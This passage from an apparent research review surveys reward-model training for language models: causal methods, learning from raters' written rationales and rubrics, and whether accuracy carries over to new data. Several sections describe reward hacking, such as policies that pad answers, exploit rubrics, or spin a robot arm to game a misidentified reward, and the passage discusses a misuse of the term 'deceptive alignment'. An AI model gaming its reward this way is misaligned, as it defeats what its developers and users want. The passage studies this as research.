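The supporting theory also assumes that changing a real cause of quality never changes a spurious feature. This is false for the Berlin Wall answers, where adding useful background makes an answer longer. Srivastava and colleagues accept that such effects occur. Researchers have since tried to control the edits more tightly. *DynaCF* (2026), for instance, uses domain-specific rules instead of letting a language model rewrite freely.

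A more basic limitation is that no rater sees the edited answers. The language model determines which attributes matter, and Crome assumes the edited version is better or worse accordingly. Crome therefore teaches a reward model what raters should choose according to the language model, which may differ from what they would choose.

### Who decides what counts as a cause?

The difference matters when developers and raters disagree. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that developers often regard as faults: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were the model's rewrites. Unlike Crome's developers, they asked people to judge the pairs, with 100 pairs for each feature.

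Reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Many people do seem to want lists, however. Raters chose the formatted version about as often as the reward models did, and in a sample of the models' training data, people picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

The researchers then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the supposed fault always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large drops for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already scored flattery lower than people did, and the extra training widened the gap.

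Similarly, some participants in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* explicitly asked for length, so a method that removes all of length's influence would fail to reflect their request.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that data can show which features are spurious under certain assumptions, but those assumptions still require a decision from the developer. In the simpler version, the developer names a spurious attribute, such as length. The method then recovers all the features that are statistically independent of length and discards the rest. It would also discard historical background, because answers that contain it are longer.

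In the other version, the developer does not name any features and relies on differences between raters. Each rater's score depends on some of the features, and the method keeps those that all raters share. This finds the right features only if every rater responds to every legitimate feature and no spurious feature influences all of them. The method would therefore treat historical detail as spurious if only some raters like it, and length as legitimate if every rater mistakes it for effort. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor shared by all raters is "indistinguishable from a true causal one". More varied raters are less likely to share a spurious factor, but they are also less likely to share all the legitimate ones.

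### Causes and good reasons

A developer who knew exactly what caused the ratings would still have to decide what to reward, because people sometimes choose for bad reasons and overlook good ones. The table lists four features the long Berlin Wall answer might have.

| Feature of the long answer | Does it affect the vote? | Is it a good reason to choose between the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Background that raters wanted | Yes | Yes |
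| Length that raters mistook for effort | Yes | No |
| Wrong date that nobody noticed | No | Yes |
| Phrase that happens to be common in winning answers | No | No |

A causal model of the ratings correctly ignores the common phrase, which a predictive model might reward. But it rewards length, because raters respond to it, and gives no weight to the date. If the developer corrected 1963 to 1961 and the long answer still won 73% of the time, the experiment would show only that the mistake had no effect on these raters, not that it was unimportant.

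If raters truly prefer padding, a policy that pads its answers is exploiting a cause of the ratings, so learning P(win | do(long)) would not stop it. This weakens Fokoué's diagnosis of reward hacking. Srivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by defining causal attributes as those that determine quality, but then someone has to say what quality is before using the method.

Defenders can reply that causal methods at least let developers measure a feature's effect on ratings before deciding whether to reward it. For features that people can interpret, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose measuring the average chance that an answer with the feature beats one without it when the two are otherwise alike. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of answer in the average, since lists may help in a recipe and hurt in a condolence letter.

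Measuring an effect also makes it safer to correct. Suppose the developer replaces the three paragraphs of history with equally long filler, and this version beats the short answer 62% of the time. The score gap is ln(62/38), or about 0.5, so length alone seems to account for half of the long answer's advantage of 1.0. To stop rewarding length, the developer could subtract 0.5 and the long answer would stay ahead, whereas subtracting a guess of 1.5 would put it behind. The estimate could be too low, because raters may recognize filler and penalize it. With 100 raters it would also have a standard error of about 0.2, so measuring many small effects would take a lot of ratings.

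The best way to obtain such measurements is to collect data differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider the gold standard to be experiments that randomly assign prompts and answers across a representative group of people. They also suggest generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, focusing on features whose effects the model estimates with the least certainty, and balancing the pairs across groups of raters. These methods would remove the correlation between what people ask and what they like, and supply combinations of features that rarely occur together.

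Randomizing only the format is less convincing. Fokoué suggests assigning response templates at random to isolate the effect of quality on people's preferences. This works only if templates affect preferences through quality alone, which is doubtful when people like lists for their own sake.

Random assignment also has the drawback that a layperson who receives a specialist's question may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, whereas people who write their own questions usually know what they wanted to find out. Experiments can also test only the features that somebody thought to vary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend asking raters to explain their choices too, since their explanations may reveal features the developer missed.

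## The case for learning from stated reasons

Developers can also ask raters why they preferred an answer. Researchers call the stated reason a rationale. Someone who picked the short Berlin Wall answer might write that the other one gives the wrong date for the Wall's construction. Developers then know which of the hundreds of differences between the two texts mattered to that rater. They would need many comparisons to learn this from votes alone.

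Supporters of this approach want a reward model to judge answers based on the reasons people give for their ratings. The model can write a critique of an answer before scoring it, check the answer against a list of criteria, or learn from explanations that raters wrote.

### Writing a critique first

A standard reward model turns an answer into a number in a single pass, so it has to spot the wrong date and weigh it against the extra history without writing anything down. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, let the model write first. Their training has three steps:

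1. A language model learns to write critiques by imitating examples, which cover both the preferred and the rejected answers.
2. The model writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the examples.
3. The researchers add a layer that outputs a score based on the question, the answer and the critique. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that keeps the model practiced at writing critiques.

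The second step matters because the finished model will have only its own critiques to work from, so its scoring has to suit them. Compared with standard reward models, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller when the models picked the best of 16 answers, at 1.84 and 0.89 points. Skipping the second step lowered those best-of-16 results by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than the gains themselves.

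No person wrote these critiques. A larger language model produced the examples and decided which answers were preferred, so the experiment shows that writing critiques helps, but it doesn't test whether human reasons do. The quality of the critiques also matters. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), one small reward model judged 54.5% of reasoning comparisons correctly without critiques, 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, and 43.1% with critiques by a small Llama 2 model.

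Human raters' notes tend to be too brief to make good training targets. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, reports that training a reward model to reproduce raters' concise notes brought no significant improvement. The researchers trained it on expanded versions of the notes instead.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric sets out the reasons in advance, as a written list of criteria. Another model usually checks whether an answer meets each one. A rubric for the Berlin Wall question might look like this:

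| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 9 November 1989 as the date | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains no factual errors | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains how the Wall came to open | 2 | No | Yes |

A simple way to score an answer is to add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the total weight. The short answer gets 0.8 and the long one 0.7. If the last two weights were swapped, the long answer would win by the same margin. Someone still has to decide how much an error matters compared with useful background, but a rubric lets anyone see that decision. If the model checking the criteria doesn't have the correct date for the start of construction, 1961, the long answer gets a perfect score.

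Writing a rubric by hand for every prompt is expensive. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a cheaper method for questions in medicine and science. A language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubric then serves directly as the reward for training a policy.

Rubrics are attractive mainly because they allow reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer. They can help even where a program can, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), because a correct final answer doesn't show how the policy reached it. In mathematics, for instance, a rubric can penalize spurious steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

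*Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of the scale and cost. The researchers trained a small policy on part of a set of 402 prompts, for which experts had written an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Paying a model to do all the scoring cost about $12. (A policy can also learn to exploit a rubric, as it can any reward.)

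A rubric explains ratings only if its criteria are the ones raters care about. Criteria that a language model derives from a reference answer contain no information about raters. Researchers have also tried to extract principles from existing preference data, but it is more direct to use the reasons raters wrote.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many recent reward models write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Developers usually train these generative reward models by rewarding every verdict that matches the raters'. But a guess between two answers is right half the time, so this training also rewards bad reasons that happen to come with the right verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, even in leading models. They found this mismatch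 extremely rare on mathematics problems, where the same kind of training works well because bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

They also found that it is hard to recognize a flawed critique without human reasons to compare it with. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged critiques correctly 73% of the time unaided and 92% when it compared their main points with those of human critiques. The sample is tiny, but two weaker models also improved a lot.

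*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who froze during a presentation. One answer sympathizes and offers advice in bullet points. The other talks about the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. A reward model correctly picks the first, but only because bullet points are easy to scan. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points without learning to sympathize.

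Training a model on verdicts alone can increase the share of its correct verdicts that come with wrong reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy on one dataset rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

### Matching the raters' reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how far a model's reasons agree with those of raters, and then train on the result. They use HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared answers and explained their judgments in writing. The measurement works as follows:

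1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments on each pair into atomic reasons, each making one specific point about the answers. It merges duplicates and drops remarks that are vague, subjective or contradicted by another comment.
2. The model under test reads the same pair, lists its own reasons in order of importance, and gives a verdict.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that identifies the same fault just as precisely scores 1, and a generic complaint scores 0.
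4. Each of the model's reasons can count toward only one of the experts' reasons, so a single broad complaint can't match several of them.

The model's rationale consistency is then

total score of the best matches / number of human reasons

averaged over all comparisons. The test set has 1,000 comparisons, with an average of 4.4 human reasons each, and every model has to list the same number of reasons so that long lists bring no advantage.

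In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance", with a "count limit 100". The experts preferred the second of two sets. They noted that the first set left out the name Tips, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, and that the second didn't mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second set, so a score based only on verdicts would rate them equally. But o3-mini's explanation cited the set's heading "Under 100 Characters", its emojis and its clearly labeled options. None of these matched the experts' four reasons, so it scored 0%. The explanation from o3, the larger model, covered the ads' lengths, the missing name and a fault in the second set, and scored 75%.

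The example also shows a weakness of the measure. The user never said whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words, and the first set has only about 65 words. If the user meant words, o3 got credit for misreading the limit the same way the experts did.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. The best reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy. Using a different model to do the matching made little difference. The researchers call reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term usually means that an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue different goals later. These experiments give no evidence that o3-mini was hiding anything.

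### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

To train a reward model on reasons, Wang and colleagues use a score that also depends on their order. For each matched reason in the model's list, they calculate the share of reasons up to that point that match. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the model found two of them. If it listed those two first, the score is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If it opened with a vague remark and put them second and third, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.29. The full reward is

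reward = rationale score × verdict score

where the verdict score is 1 if the verdict matches the experts' and 0 otherwise. A right verdict without a single matching reason therefore earns nothing, and neither do good reasons with a wrong verdict.

The researchers trained two models with this reward and two with the verdict score alone, keeping everything else the same. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects subtle differences and is unaffected by style, and JudgeBench tests it on difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning.

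| Model | Reward | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. Both versions learned to predict the verdicts equally well, so tracking only verdict accuracy during training would not have revealed this difference.

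Before training, 17.8% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. Training on verdicts alone raised this share to 62.0%, while the combined reward almost eliminated such reasons. The share of reasons that dealt only with style rose from 3.8% to 26.2% with verdict-only training but stayed near 3% with the combined reward. But on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons by different raters, the combined reward raised rationale consistency by only about 0.01, while verdict-only training lowered it by 0.07.

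Wang and colleagues then used the larger reward models to train policies. On a creative-writing benchmark, the policy scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only reward model, and 69.1% with the one that had also learned from reasons. They think the reward model that learned from reasons was better at checking requirements such as word limits, which a policy can otherwise ignore. On a set of hard prompts, the two policies scored 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping margins of error.

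Rewarding only the model's reasons failed. Because correct verdicts earned no reward, the model often gave verdicts that didn't follow from its reasons, and in 7.8% of cases the verdict contradicted them.

Adding the two scores, with a weight of 0.8 on reasons and 0.2 on the verdict, gave an average accuracy of 85.5% on the two benchmarks, slightly above the 84.6% from multiplying them. But the model's reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% with multiplication. When the scores are added, the model can earn up to 0.8 for good reasons even if its verdict is wrong, so it can learn the two tasks separately.

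### When most of the data has no reasons

Written reasons are scarce because writing one takes a rater much longer than clicking on the better response. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a more typical mixture of 60,000 comparisons, only 12,000 of which came with human critiques. They used two base models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks.

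| Training method | 4B model (%) | 12B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, all 60,000 comparisons | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' rationale reward, 12,000 comparisons | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH, all 60,000 comparisons | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The rationale reward of Wang and colleagues did not improve results here. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the method needs human reasons and so had only a fifth of the data. It still came close, which suggests that each comparison with reasons taught the model more than a vote alone. But a developer with many votes and few rationales would gain nothing by discarding the votes.

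EnGRICH uses both. One model learns from the human critiques to write a rubric for any comparison, listing the points that a good critique of those two answers should cover. A second model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points matched, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. An error counts twice as much as an omission. The reward model gets this score as a bonus when its verdict is right, including on the 48,000 comparisons without human critiques. When all its attempts at a comparison are wrong, it tries again with the rubric but without the raters' preference.

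Performance rose with the number of human critiques, even though the total number of comparisons stayed the same. This is better evidence that human reasons are valuable than the comparison of methods is, because EnGRICH also benefits from a large language model that converts the critiques into rubrics.

### Putting one person's preferences into words

Reasons can also help a developer learn what a single person likes from a few choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, not names early in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry model has no such common sense, so it attributes the choice to all 4,096 numbers that describe each option in the paper's experiments.

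Their method limits the model to a few dimensions with names that people can understand:

1. It samples pairs of options, such as movies, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. The language model groups these reasons into themes and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for movies or "privacy" for moral dilemmas.
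4. The language model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns its comparisons into scores.
5. A regression finds the direction in the 4,096-number space that best matches each dimension's scores.

With 10 dimensions, a person's preferences come down to 10 weights, which 20 choices can say something about.

The users don't write any of these reasons, but they can correct what the model infers from them. After each choice, the program shows three statements about the user's tastes, for instance that they love emotionally rich movies. In one version, users affirm or remove each statement. In the other, they can move it to any of five levels from "skip" to "love". The final weights minimize

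loss on choices + (λ/2) × (size of weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the user's edits)²

where λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The edits therefore work as a first guess that enough choices can override.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose movies. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first row compares the named dimensions with the same number of random directions, and the other two show what the edits added to the named dimensions.

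| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Users affirm or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Users choose among five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the −0.7. The edits helped less as the model saw more choices. The researchers chose the strength of the penalties by cross-validation after the experiment, because the settings used during it had given the edits too much weight.

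Random directions are a weak baseline. The 10 directions along which the options vary most are a stronger one, though they have no names. The named dimensions predicted better than these 10 on dilemmas and about equally well on movies, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

It is less clear how well this would work for chatbots. The researchers also derived 15 dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but didn't test them on people. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% in the two experiments.

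### Do people know why they chose?

The main objection to learning from stated reasons is that people are often wrong about why they made a judgment. The classic source is a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and strongly favored the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked why, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their judgments, and instead offer whatever cause seems plausible.

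Raters probably do the same. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* they chose the second answer more often than the first, but a rater is unlikely to give the order of the answers as a reason. Someone who mistakes length for effort will probably call the long Berlin Wall answer thorough. Language models can also justify a verdict after reaching it, and the reasons they write may not describe what led to it.

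If this is right, rationale consistency measures whether a model agrees with the reasons people state, not whether it judges as they do. GPT-5 edits those reasons before they are compared and removes subjective remarks, even though a rater who writes "I just liked it more" may be giving the most honest account. A low score is also hard to interpret, because two careful raters can prefer the same answer for different good reasons.

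The gains in accuracy from training on stated reasons hold whether or not those reasons moved the raters, because the benchmarks count only verdicts. The training probably helps because a stated reason can be true and relevant without having caused the choice. If an expert faults an advertisement for exceeding 100 characters, a model that learns to count characters becomes a better judge even if the expert decided on other grounds. Stated reasons may thus be better evidence of what people think should count than of what swayed them, which could be an advantage for a developer who wants to reward quality.

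Learning from stated reasons doesn't help with mistakes that raters overlook, however. If most of the 73 raters who chose the long Berlin Wall answer missed the wrong date, they would praise the history in their rationales without mentioning 1963. Wang and colleagues' reward would then be zero for a reward model that detected the error and picked the short answer, however good its reasons. Asking for rationales may lead raters to check more carefully, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but their experiments didn't test this.

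Lai and colleagues' results depend even less on human self-knowledge. They compared several reward models by the quality of the policies trained on them. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only weakly with policy quality (0.37), while a score that required both the right verdict and the right reasons had a correlation of 0.95. But that score did about as well on two datasets that contain no human reasons (0.92 and 0.96). For those, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons after seeing which answer had won, so the results provide no evidence that the reasons have to come from people. The score may still be useful for choosing a reward model, though the evidence comes from only a handful of models, some of which the researchers had trained to do well on it.

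The objection does not apply to the largest effect in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, because a language model generated the named dimensions as sensible reasons, and the researchers tested them on people's choices without asking anyone to explain themselves. The edits do rely on self-knowledge, and they improved predictions in three of four cases, so people evidently know something about what they like.

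The remaining case is what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. People who affirmed or removed statements about their taste in movies clearly preferred the resulting summary to one made without their edits, even though the edits had not improved the predictions. So a developer can't treat people's approval of an explanation as proof that it is accurate.

The objection is strongest against treating a reward model's written reasons as an account of how it reached its verdict. Wang and colleagues got their most accurate reward model by adding the two scores, but about one in six of its verdicts contradicted its reasons. Multiplying the scores made the reasons and verdicts agree, but agreement alone doesn't show that the verdicts came from the reasons.

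For prediction, though, learning from reasons helped in most of these experiments. Adding a true cause to a model can make its predictions worse when ratings are scarce, as in the regression on length and accuracy, but reasons also add information. A vote between two answers carries at most one bit, while a sentence about a wrong date identifies the error, and a short list of sensible dimensions leaves the model fewer coefficients to estimate.

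## Does accuracy carry over to new conditions

Under new conditions, a reward model may rank unfamiliar answers badly, and a policy trained on it may turn out badly even if the model's rankings looked good beforehand. Accuracy on held-out ratings is supposed to guard against both problems, so researchers have deliberately changed the conditions to test how well it does.

### When two qualities stop going together

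Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran an experiment in which they knew the right ranking exactly. The UltraFeedback dataset scores each answer from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction-following. They invented a rater who always prefers the answer with the higher value of

reward = 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction-following

and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on this rater's choices, without showing the models either score. There were four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. They differed only in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness went with an advantage in instruction-following.

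The informative comparisons are again those in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If answer A is one point more truthful than answer B but one point worse at following instructions, the reward difference is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so B has the higher reward. A model that gives truthfulness the larger weight gets this pair wrong. The researchers therefore tested each model both on new pairs like those in its training set and on pairs in which the more truthful answer was always worse at following instructions.

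| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs (%) | Accuracy on opposed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

As the correlation rises, accuracy falls by 6.7 points on opposed pairs but by only 1.7 on similar ones. Only about 14% of the pairs in the ordinary test are opposed when the correlation is 0.9, so a 6.7-point drop on them would lower overall accuracy by only about one point.

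Correlation accounts for only part of the gap between the two columns. Even the model trained on uncorrelated qualities does 4.8 points worse on opposed pairs, which is about half of the 9.8-point gap in the bottom row. This is probably because the qualities partly cancel out and leave a smaller difference to detect.

The 0.6 row is the most realistic because its correlation is close to the one in UltraFeedback as a whole. More data should help in principle, as in the example of length and accuracy. The researchers trained only a small network on top of a frozen language model. A reward model that adjusts the whole language model might separate the two qualities better.

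### When raters judge only their own kind of prompt

In the second experiment, the rater's goal was correlated with the type of prompt. Another research team had added synthetic labels to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, estimating how each group of raters would have judged the other group's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore choose how many of the 30,000 training comparisons paired one group's goal with the other group's prompts.

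They compared a standard model, which takes the rater's goal as an extra input, with their two causally inspired designs. One design has a separate score for each goal, and the other adds the adversary. The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases.

| Mismatched cases in training (%) | Standard (%) | Separate scores (%) | Separate scores and adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
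| 20 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

With 20% mismatched cases, the adversary design beats the standard model by 4.6 points. It also beats a standard model that had 50% mismatched cases, so here the better design helped more than the extra variety in the data.

When the data contains no mismatched cases, the order reverses. Every model's accuracy stays below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the adversary design does worst. Each of its two scores is trained on only one type of prompt, and the data provides no way to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the prompt.

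A developer who used held-out accuracy to choose among the models trained without any mismatched cases would have picked the one that transferred worst. On matched cases, the standard model scored 64.1%, the model with separate scores 67.9%, and the model with the adversary 68.4%.

The experiment also favored the causal designs by giving them every rater's goal, which ordinary preference data rarely includes.

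### From one dataset to another

Real datasets differ in many ways at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one of three helpfulness datasets, or one of three harmlessness datasets, and tested them on the other two of the same kind. They were studying whether a small model can supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters learned from the original labels, then labeled new comparisons to train a model with 8 billion.

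The larger model sometimes scored higher than its teacher on the dataset it was trained on and lower on other datasets, or the reverse. One Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.1 points below its teacher on that dataset, but about 8 points above it on each of the other two. A Qwen model also trained on HelpSteer3 scored 0.3 points above its teacher on that dataset, but 2.6 points below it on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

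Le and colleagues also compared these models with a ceiling, the accuracy that the larger model reaches with the original labels. Under the simplest training method, the models fell short of it by an average of 1.0 points on their own datasets and 6.4 points on the others. The small teacher's mistakes accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The rest came from the change of dataset and would have remained even with perfect labels.

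Their remedy, called ANCHOR, doesn't look for causes. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × (change in internal representation)²

ANCHOR penalizes the distance between the reward model's representation of an answer and the original language model's. The idea is that a language model already has broadly useful features for judging text, and that training on one dataset distorts them. On Llama and HelpSteer3, the penalty raised the larger model's lead over its teacher on Anthropic's data from 1.5 to 8.2 points. ANCHOR was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This suggests that a reward model can transfer better without anyone explaining the ratings, which supports the predictive side.

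A reward model that has learned nothing false can still be less accurate on another dataset, because the raters may have different preferences. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's data come from different raters with different instructions. If one group likes detail and the other likes brevity, even a perfect model of the first group's ratings will mispredict some of the second group's. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, answer styles, rating procedures and standards, so their results can't show how much each difference matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first experiment avoids this ambiguity because they used the same rule to label every comparison.

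### Accurate rewards and failed robots

Training a policy changes the data too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

Each task came with a true reward, which the researchers used in place of human raters:

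1. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random some of the time. This produced recordings that ranged from skilled to hopeless.
2. They compared the recordings in pairs, preferred whichever had the higher true reward, and trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons.
3. They measured the reward model's accuracy on comparisons between 60 new recordings.
4. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards.

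In each pair of figures below, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first and the policy trained on the true reward second.

| Task | Test accuracy (%) | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10 / 83 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60 / 99 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1 / 97 |

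The reward models ranked at least 92% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them mostly failed. The failed policies received higher learned reward than the successful ones, so poor policy training can't explain the failures.

The policy folded the reaching arm and spun it very fast. In the recordings, speed was weakly correlated with reward, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The model still correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached its target in the test recordings. But the policy could spin the arm far faster than anything in the recordings, and at that speed even a small weight outweighed everything else.

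Speed is a distractor here, meaning that the true reward for reaching doesn't depend on it. When Tien and colleagues removed distractors from the reward model's input, the policy improved drastically, though test accuracy rose only slightly. The more distractors they left in, the worse the policy did. This supports the causal approach in a case where someone knows which features to remove.

Feeding is a harder case for that approach. In nearly all of the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two are the same in front of the face, but behind it the signed distance keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. Removing distractors didn't help, because the spoon's position does matter. The error was in the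 formula, and only recordings of a spoon behind the head could have corrected it.

A missing feature can be just as damaging. When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant information. The task was still possible without seeing the food, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time under that restriction.

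Higher test accuracy did not reliably indicate a better reward model. With two kinds of imperfect rater, test accuracy was at least as high as with a flawless rater, but the policies were far worse. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

The experiment used small networks, simple simulated tasks, and formulas as raters, so we can't infer much about chatbots from the exact numbers. But it isolates the mechanism well, because the true reward is known and the reward models had plenty of the usual kind of data.

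*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested whether better-chosen comparisons would help. In three of its six tasks, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water that ripples whenever the agent moves. Successful recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

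Their method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, has the rater place it in an ordered list of those already ranked, and infers from its position how it compares with each of them. In a version of the task with lava to avoid, the average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard training. The standard method's results varied widely because the reward model learned the right goal in only some runs. Every method did badly on one of the six tasks, and the statistical evidence for an improvement on the other five is modest.

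Because the method picks from existing recordings, it can correct the mistake about the water only if at least one shows the agent stopping somewhere other than the goal. Raters' stated reasons might help even with fewer such recordings. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy when correlations change.

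### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Chatbot developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and measured how well its scores predict reward models' performance in use. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users and had not been published before. On most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

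The benchmark predicted well how reward models would perform when picking the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Across 113 models, the correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of the models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Weak reward models produced weak policies, but greater accuracy made almost no difference among reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. Their policies performed roughly as well as a comparable policy trained on the same kind of preference data without a reward model, which scored 60.3.

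Some top-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and data instead of downloading the finished model. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but "not sufficient".

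Picking the best of 16 answers is the easier test because the starting policy writes all of them, while reinforcement learning moves the policy to new answers. The difference between the two results may also be partly due to chance, since 17 models provide much less evidence than 113. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which would hide any decline under prolonged optimization.

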